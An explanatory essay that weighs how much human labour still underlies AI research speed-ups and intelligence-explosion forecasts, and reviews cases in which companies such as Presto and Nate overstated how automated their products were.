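The formula assumes that the human part takes as long as before, and that nobody can rearrange the tasks or do them in parallel. In practice, a researcher can judge one project while agents work on others. She could then finish a project every two days, five times her previous rate, although each project would still take 2.8 days. A laboratory could also hire more people or drop its least useful reviews.

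But AI can also create work for people. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If checking AI's work added one day to the ten-day project, the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.6.

### How much help AI research still needs

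In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, according to Fortune (2026).

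OpenAI's announcement *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the company's own measurements of how agents performed on tasks its researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out the unclear cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

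We can't use that figure as *h* because it is a share of tasks, not time. If a person spends 15 minutes helping with a six-hour task, *h* is about 4% and the speed-up could be as high as 24-fold. If they first need two hours to understand what the agent has done, *h* is at least a third and the speed-up is at most threefold. The total time people spend on interventions therefore matters more than how often they intervene.

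In mid-August, OpenAI also counted 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. In the ten-day project, the human share of the time likewise grows from 20% to 71%.

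Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or above, but none had reached level 5.

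About two-thirds of the work was therefore at level 3. Suppose these percentages are shares of time, and Claude did the 26% instantly and without supervision. If nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A much larger speed-up would have to come mainly from work that people still direct closely.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records and plans to publish it regularly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. The size of the increase since February is more convincing than the exact figure of 26%.

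Outside researchers have found a clearer gap between engineering and research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper.

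The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the graders said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests on weak data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also stopped with more than half of their model budgets unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days but showed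 many of the same weaknesses.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. The papers' weaknesses still matter because the speed-up formula assumes that AI's part of the work is usable. If an agent spends 100 hours on competent engineering for the wrong experiment, that work doesn't save any time.

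*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites more favourable results on research judgement from Anthropic's own tests. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The two findings are compatible, because choosing a good next step is easier than recognising after three days that a whole project needs a new direction.

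### When human experts have no better data to offer

People also help by supplying training data, and this help might run out just as AI research speeds up. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, examines a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly constant. Forethought expects such an explosion to start roughly when an AI company could make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.

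One objection is that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought replies that AI would first invent a learning method about as efficient as a person's. For each job, a thousand people could then record their work for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience in that job. Patel finds this plan implausible.

Forethought supports its reply by pointing out that learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. The method behind AlphaZero could learn both chess and Go, and the transformer, the network design behind language models, also works for images and sound. These methods do work in many fields, but they needed a lot of data in each one, so they don't show that a method that learns quickly from computer tasks would learn as quickly in a hospital.

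Another objection is that the amount of training data can't keep growing exponentially. Forethought answers that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and that researchers can use the same data in many experiments. This answer covers the quantity of data but not its quality, and Forethought accepts that better data may account for much of the measured progress in software.

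Much of the better data has come from people, and its quality has moved closer to that of the best experts' work, a level Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling". Laboratories can't buy demonstrations above that level, so AI has to create them by thinking for longer or by practising on tasks with checkable results.

Forethought expects progress beyond the level of human experts to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. AlphaGo Zero went beyond human data in this way, although the rules of Go gave it a perfect check. Experts may also remain useful after AI surpasses them, since a person can write a test for a program they couldn't have written.

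The last obstacle is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials and posts about it and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. AI could write some, but current models need a great deal of varied text to learn an idea well, and they often learn less from text written by AI. As a result, models could match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them when working with a new one that AI invented.

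Forethought concludes that these obstacles would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long.

### Whether progress would still accelerate

Forethought illustrates its conclusion with an intelligence explosion in which AI takes 4 months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of human data makes both steps 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first, so progress accelerates.

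This works because the delay multiplies both steps by the same number. Suppose instead that the steps would have taken 4 and 3.5 months, and that the shortage multiplies the first by 1.5 and the second by 1.8. They now take 6 and 6.3 months, so progress no longer accelerates. In Forethought's example, the second step would have to become more than six times as long for progress to stop accelerating. The conclusion is fairly safe if progress would have accelerated sharply without the shortage, but not if it would have accelerated only slightly.

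Forethought assumes an equal delay because neither step can draw on better human data once AI has passed the ceiling. The delay could grow if AI's work becomes harder to check as it moves further from what people understand. It could also shrink as AI learns to master new ideas from less text. Forethought also notes that data may already have been getting harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. In that case, past trends would already include the slowdown, and progress might speed up more than expected afterwards.

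If people instead had to spend a fixed two months on every step, Forethought's steps of 4 months and 1 month would take 6 and 3 months, and a third step of a week would take about two months and a week. Progress would accelerate at first, but no step could take less than two months. The speed-up formula has the same limit, and better training data would remove it only if AI could then do the human work.

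When the intelligence explosion starts, Forethought expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which AI has little training data. It estimates very roughly that people and AI together would then supply ten times as much research labour. It attributes about half of software progress to labour and the rest to computing, so software progress would speed up by a factor of about 10^0.5, or roughly 3. Overall AI progress, which also depends on hardware, would be about twice as fast.

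A reader of the essay asked whether an explosion could start before AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Researchers who work with new methods have to keep developing good judgement about them from few examples. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weak in this kind of judgement, so the objection is serious.

Forethought says that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well reinforcement learning transfers. Most of the 2026 studies found transfer only to related tasks, which makes a delay more likely. The essay's optimistic title therefore applies mainly to the period after AI has matched human researchers. Forethought also thinks a shortage of computing power could plausibly prevent the acceleration, because some algorithmic improvements work well only in larger training runs.

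### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group made up mostly of economists, tried to measure how close AI research is to such an acceleration. They describe a loop in which better models help researchers, the research produces better algorithms, and the algorithms produce better models. Progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing power if

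(return to research) × (effect of better models on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on models) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. If their product is above 1, an improvement leads to a proportionally larger one on the next loop.

They estimate the first term at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The second term must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point higher on the index would have to increase research effort by about 15%.

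The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is an increase of 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). An increase of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high, so the true increase per point is probably below 9%.

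However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect has been increasing. Their calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop has been too weak on average since early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the latest models.

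They also expect "growth spurts", because AI will improve some parts of the research more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing. If AI cuts one of them to a tenth of that, the total falls from 100 to 55, and further improvements to that process can never bring the total below 50. This is the speed-up formula with an *h* of 0.5, except that *h* is now a share of computing instead of human time. Progress would be fast for a while and then stall until people or a better AI improved the other process.

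AI is likely to help most where a computer can check the result, such as making existing code run faster. It may help much less with designing new kinds of network, which are expensive to test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad abilities that other jobs require. Progress on the narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones improve slowly because data is lacking.

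### Which forecasts depend on human help

If laboratories have to buy expert help skill by skill, forecasts about the automation of most jobs change a lot. Suppose these jobs involve 5,000 skills and laboratories can teach models 500 a year. Teaching them all would take ten years, or less than three and a half if the laboratories' capacity doubled every year. Depue's forecast for spending on data implies nearly that rate of growth until 2030, so progress could be fast even if every skill remained expensive.

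But jobs also change. If a tenth of the trained skills went out of date each year, a laboratory that taught 500 a year would have only about 3,200 up to date after ten years, and that number would never quite reach 5,000. The skills that vary between workplaces, which Patel emphasises, would be the hardest to cover.

Forecasts about AI research would change less. It is a single field that is very valuable to the laboratories, which already employ many of its best experts. They could record how their researchers work and build training environments from those records. OpenAI could therefore meet its target for 2028 with a system that still had to be taught every other profession. The rapid automation of other jobs that Forethought expects afterwards would depend on whether that system discovered a more efficient way to learn.

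Some forecasts of faster progress could come true even with a lot of human help. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts gave a median probability of 20%, and skilled forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would triple by 2029. If human time were the only limit, progress could become three times faster with people still doing almost a third of the work.

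Other forecasts require people to withdraw almost completely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Such a system would need to choose research directions and recognise failed ones, as well as write code. The evidence so far shows people handing over engineering much faster than this kind of judgement, so it supports a moderate speed-up better than it supports Clark's forecast.

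If developers can withdraw expert help from one field after another, these forecasts become easier to believe, and so does Greenblatt's estimate that progress would be less than 25% slower with little human data. A model that learned good research judgement from a few examples could probably learn many other jobs the same way, so AI would automate research and other work closer together in time. Progress would then depend more on computing power, because AI could propose experiments faster than a laboratory could run them.

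## When AI claims leave out the human work

Forecasts of AI progress rely on reports of what AI systems have done on their own, but these reports can leave out human work. A company may hide that work from its customers or investors, or disclose it but omit it from the headline. It may credit a machine with something that people had already published. Or it may never itemise the ordinary labour that goes into training.

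US securities law suggests a way to judge such claims. Nisli (2026), in *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?*, explains that regulators have needed no new legal theory for false claims about AI, because the law already forbids deceiving investors. Sellers may not misstate an important fact, or omit one if the omission makes their other statements misleading. A fact is important, or "material", if a reasonable investor would probably care about it. We can apply the same test outside finance. A claim may be false, misleading even though every word is true, or merely incomplete, if the missing fact would not change what a reader concludes.

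### A drive-through that needed people for every order

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Between October 2022 and May 2023, the company stated in five official filings that the product eliminated human order taking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found that this was false. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version built on Presto's own technology needed a person to process every order. Software turned the customer's speech into text, workers in places such as the Philippines and India used the text to enter the order, and software read back a confirmation.

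Presto also claimed a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If an off-site worker entered all of 100 orders and restaurant staff stepped in on five, Presto's rate would be 95%, although the AI completed none of the orders alone. The claim was too generous even by this definition, since Presto admitted in December 2023 that its own technology averaged 85% and that only certain restaurants had reached 95%.

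In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders by itself, but workers still entered about 70% of orders. Executives knew how much the company relied on people. One complained in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its claims only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and the first correction was confusing. In November 2023, it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. Four weeks later, it explained that this figure applied to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that at most of the others, every order needed one.

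In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again. Presto agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) notes that the SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's finances and cooperation.

Presto's next chief executive came to see the workers as an obstacle to progress. He argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that they stepped in too often, which kept the AI from handling the unusual orders it most needed to learn from. The company began testing a version called Pure AI and warned restaurants that it would probably do worse at first. DAgger, the method in which an expert corrects a program that is driving a car, gives this idea some support, because a learner does need to experience the results of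 its own mistakes. But DAgger also needs someone to supply the right action each time, and a customer who leaves with the wrong order doesn't provide that correction.

### An app with an automation rate near zero

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI handled the checkout without human intervention. US authorities allege that people handled nearly all of the checkouts.

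In February 2020, an investor asked Saniger how often a human needed to get involved. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he answered that automation succeeded 93 to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers and main websites. He excluded problems such as failed credit cards and out-of-stock items, which made the figures sound carefully measured. At the time, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That same month, Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million.

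Investors had tried the app, but they could not see the workers behind it. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that staff could process those investors' later orders quickly. The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* adds that Nate had an internal dashboard that displayed its automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told people that the data was a trade secret.

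Nate did reduce the human share of the work in the autumn of 2021, when simple bots began to complete a significant portion of orders. The SEC argues that this still wasn't what investors had paid for. Saniger had claimed that Nate's neural networks understood web pages and used them as a consumer would, but the bots worked only on certain websites they had been specifically trained on. Nate had dismissed bots in an early presentation to investors because they crash whenever a shop adds a product. Taking people out of a process therefore doesn't show that the machine has gained general ability.

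Customers received their purchases either way, but the hidden workers mattered because of their cost. If a worker earned $6 an hour and spent five minutes on each order, a million orders would cost $500,000 in wages, and the next million would cost another $500,000. Working software could handle the second million for very little, and investors will pay far more for a company that can grow that cheaply.

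The Information cast doubt on Nate's claims in June 2022. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and investors lost tens of millions of dollars. In April 2025, prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC sued him at the same time, seeking to recover money from him and bar him from serving as a company officer or director, according to its *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he pleaded not guilty that December and that his $250,000 bond lets him live in Spain. The account of Nate therefore consists of allegations that Saniger denies, unlike the account of Presto, which comes from findings in a settlement.

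Less is certain about Builder.ai, a London start-up that sold app development and was earlier called Engineer.ai. It claimed its tools could build over 80% of a mobile app in under an hour. People Matters' *Fake AI startup's founder charged for fraudulent AI app* cites a 2019 Wall Street Journal report that human engineers did most of the work. The founder called the product "human-assisted AI", a term that acknowledges people were involved but doesn't indicate how much of the work they did. After the company collapsed in 2025, a story spread that 700 engineers in India had been posing as its AI. Former engineers have denied this, and the company openly employed people to build customers' apps. The 2019 report is a reason to doubt the marketing, but it doesn't confirm the later story.

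### The 2026 cases

Cases like these two seem to be uncommon. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) found that the SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September. Two concerned supposed trading platforms. Cryptoaiml advertised trading signals with 98% accuracy but, according to the SEC, made no trades, and TSAI Pro rented out trading bots that allegedly did not exist. The third was against GenesisAI, a marketplace for AI models that claimed to have a waiting list of customers, which the SEC alleged did not exist. GenesisAI and its former chief executive settled, and he agreed to repayments and a $50,000 penalty.

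The criminal cases were similar. In February 2026, a court sentenced Ramil Palafox to 20 years in prison. According to Nisli, Palafox had raised about $198 million, partly by advertising an AI trading platform that did not exist. In April, prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for training and business automation. News India Times' *Former Chief Executive Officer and Chief Financial Officer of Nasdaq-Listed Company Charged* reports the allegation that the company invented nearly all of its customers and its reported 2023 revenue of $421 million. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) treats the charges as conventional accounting and securities fraud at a company that presented itself as an AI business.

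None of these 2026 cases was about people secretly doing a machine's job. In the trading schemes, nobody was doing the job at all. The cases don't support the idea that much of today's AI relies on hidden workers. But they don't show that hidden labour has become rare, because the SEC and prosecutors can act only on what they discover, and customers have little reason to complain when hidden workers do the job well.

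### Remote helpers for taxis and robots

A passenger in a driverless taxi can see that nobody is at the wheel, but not whether someone is helping remotely. Waymo, the largest American operator, has publicly explained that when a car meets something confusing, such as a road closed by cones, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a path. Waymo emphasises that these workers don't steer, and that the car's software decides whether to follow the suggestion.

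In February 2026, Waymo told US senators that about 70 remote workers, some of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any one time to help its fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. At that ratio, the cars must drive themselves nearly all the time. If each worker helped one car at a time without a break, the average car could receive help at most 2.3% of the time with the whole fleet on the road, or 4.7% with half of it out.

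But we can't tell from these figures how often a car would have got stuck without help. A ten-second answer may save a journey that would otherwise have ended with the car blocking a junction. The number of journeys that needed rescue would be a better guide than the number of workers to how close the cars are to managing alone.

A self-driving car can also sound almost independent when a company reports the share of time it gets remote help, even if the distance between interventions makes it sound dependent on people. In 2023, The New York Times reported that staff at the robotaxi company Cruise had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time. These figures could both be true. A car averaging 15 miles an hour takes 10 to 20 minutes to cover that distance, so help lasting 18 to 36 seconds each time would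 take up 3% of the trip.

Calling such a car "driverless" is accurate, because nobody is driving it, but "fully autonomous" is more doubtful. Engineers use the phrase for a car that can reach a safe stop by itself, while an ordinary reader may take it to mean that the car never needs help. If a company explains its remote workers on its website but leaves them out of its advertising, it has told the truth, but many of its customers will still think the cars never need help.

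Home robots can depend heavily on remote workers. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 NEO robot in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could control the robot remotely, at times the owner approved, to do chores it had not yet learned. The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried NEO before the launch and reported that a person controlled it in everything she saw it do. 1X also uses these sessions to train the robot to do the chores on its own later.

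That is a reasonable way to develop a robot, and buyers who read the terms know about it. But a film of a remote-controlled robot folding laundry is evidence about the robot's hands and motors, not its intelligence. The film misleads unless a caption identifies who was in control. A buyer would also need to know what share of chores the robot finishes alone.

Software companies also put important details in the small print. OpenAI explained the difference between GPT-6 Astra's harness and GPT-5.6 Sol's only in a footnote. Its account of the February First Proof contest was better because it described its staff's suggestions in the main text.

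### Solutions that were already published

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

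The words "previously unsolved" made the claim false. "Found solutions" alone would only have been misleading, since it can mean either discovering a proof or locating an existing one. The human work left out was done by the mathematicians who had proved the results, some of them decades earlier, rather than by employees or contractors.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the literature, but he pointed out how hard such searches can be. He was right, as Google's experts later found when they checked Aletheia's answers. A system that searches well is valuable, but recognising an existing proof doesn't show that it can invent one. Anyone who forecasts progress by counting the open problems that AI has solved would have wrongly included ten that people had already solved.

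In a September 2026 dispute, human findings may have reached an AI model more directly. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. "Helped discover" allows for human partners, and Claude could have contributed something new after reading four years of the group's work. But if the group's findings already contained the central idea, a reader who credited Claude with the discovery would be badly mistaken, even if every word of the announcement was true. How much credit Claude deserves depends on what the group gave it, when, and what Claude added. A dated record of the conversations could show most of this. Anthropic could also give the same version of Claude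 the same data without the group's findings and see how far it gets.

### Whether laboratories hide their training labour

Some critics more broadly accuse AI laboratories of concealing how much they depend on human labour because admitting it would make AGI look further away. TechRadar's *The AI lie*, an opinion piece from soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, compares modern AI to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. The writer claims that tens of millions of people are involved in almost every step of generative AI, and that the big companies have too much to lose by admitting it.

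The writer is the chief executive of Pearl AI Search, a division of JustAnswer, which sells answers from human professionals. The article recommends that AI companies put human experts at the centre of their products, which would suit JustAnswer's business well. This commercial interest is a reason to check the charge, but not to dismiss it.

Much of the charge that AI companies need to hide the human work behind their systems is wrong, because several have described that work in their own documents. OpenAI disclosed its contractors' work on InstructGPT, DeepSeek disclosed its annotators' work on R1, and Google disclosed that experts helped with its olympiad system. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reported 27,540 human-approved examples for tuning and more than 1.4 million human comparisons of replies. Anthropic's published accounts of its Claude models list data-labelling services and paid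 contractors among the sources of training data, and OpenAI's accounts of its own models mention human trainers.

The comparison with the Mechanical Turk also leaves out when people help. The hidden player chose every move during the game, just as Nate's contractors allegedly completed each purchase. A doctor who graded a chatbot's answers last year isn't choosing its words when a patient asks a question today. The doctor's grades may still have made the answer possible, which supporters of the substitute view can cite. But it is false to call a chatbot running alone a disguised person.

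The charge is better supported when it concerns how much human work went into a model. A company that mentions paid contractors in a single line leaves out how many people worked on the model, in which professions, for how long, and how closely their tasks resembled the tests it later passed. Much of the best evidence about the size of this trade came from a supplier's leaked accounts. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold these details, since a list of purchased tasks would show rivals what to buy. They may also like the impression that their models learned everything by themselves. Outsiders can't tell which motive is at work, because either would lead a company to publish the same brief disclosure.

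Leaving out the human work usually makes a claim incomplete rather than misleading. A reader can believe that a chatbot passed a law exam without knowing how many hours lawyers worked on it. The omission becomes serious when a company presents the score as evidence of general ability. If a company says its model can do accounting without special preparation, but it bought thousands of accounting tasks to train it, the claim is false, even if the company openly admits elsewhere that it employs contractors.

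### What a truthful report should state

A report of an assisted result should say who helped, when, how often, how many attempts the system made, and who chose among them. Presto's rate was misleading because "intervention" seemed to cover everyone, but the company had counted only people inside the restaurant. A report should include everyone who helped, including contractors, remote staff and outside researchers.

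A report on an AI result should distinguish people's preparation from their help during the task and from their choosing or repairing the answer afterwards. It should also list any unpublished findings that people gave the system, which could have prevented much of the argument over the enzyme. If the system found its answer in published work, the report should name that work. Ordinary training labour needs less detail, unless the training closely resembled the task.

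To show how often people helped, a report needs to give the total as well as the count, such as 70 out of every 100 orders. It should also describe the help, since a count alone can mislead. The number of attempts has to include failures and abandoned problems. The report also needs to say whether a person or a program picked the published answer and, if a person did, whether they already knew the right answer.

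Honest reporting also needs someone responsible for it. The SEC found that for more than two years, nobody at Presto was formally responsible for making sure its filings were accurate, even though several executives had noticed the problem. Outsiders can't check a company's description without logs or transcripts, so a laboratory that wants others to believe an important result should keep those records and let independent experts read them.

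Describing the human work doesn't have to take up much space. Presto could have written: "Off-site workers enter every order. Restaurant staff also step in on about 15% of them." For the domino problem, a complete report might read: "The model made 20 attempts. After the twelfth, a mathematician told it to look at the right-hand end of the strip. Three later attempts reached 89, and the mathematician, who knew the answer, chose the clearest." The headline would need only three more words: "AI solves tiling problem after a hint."
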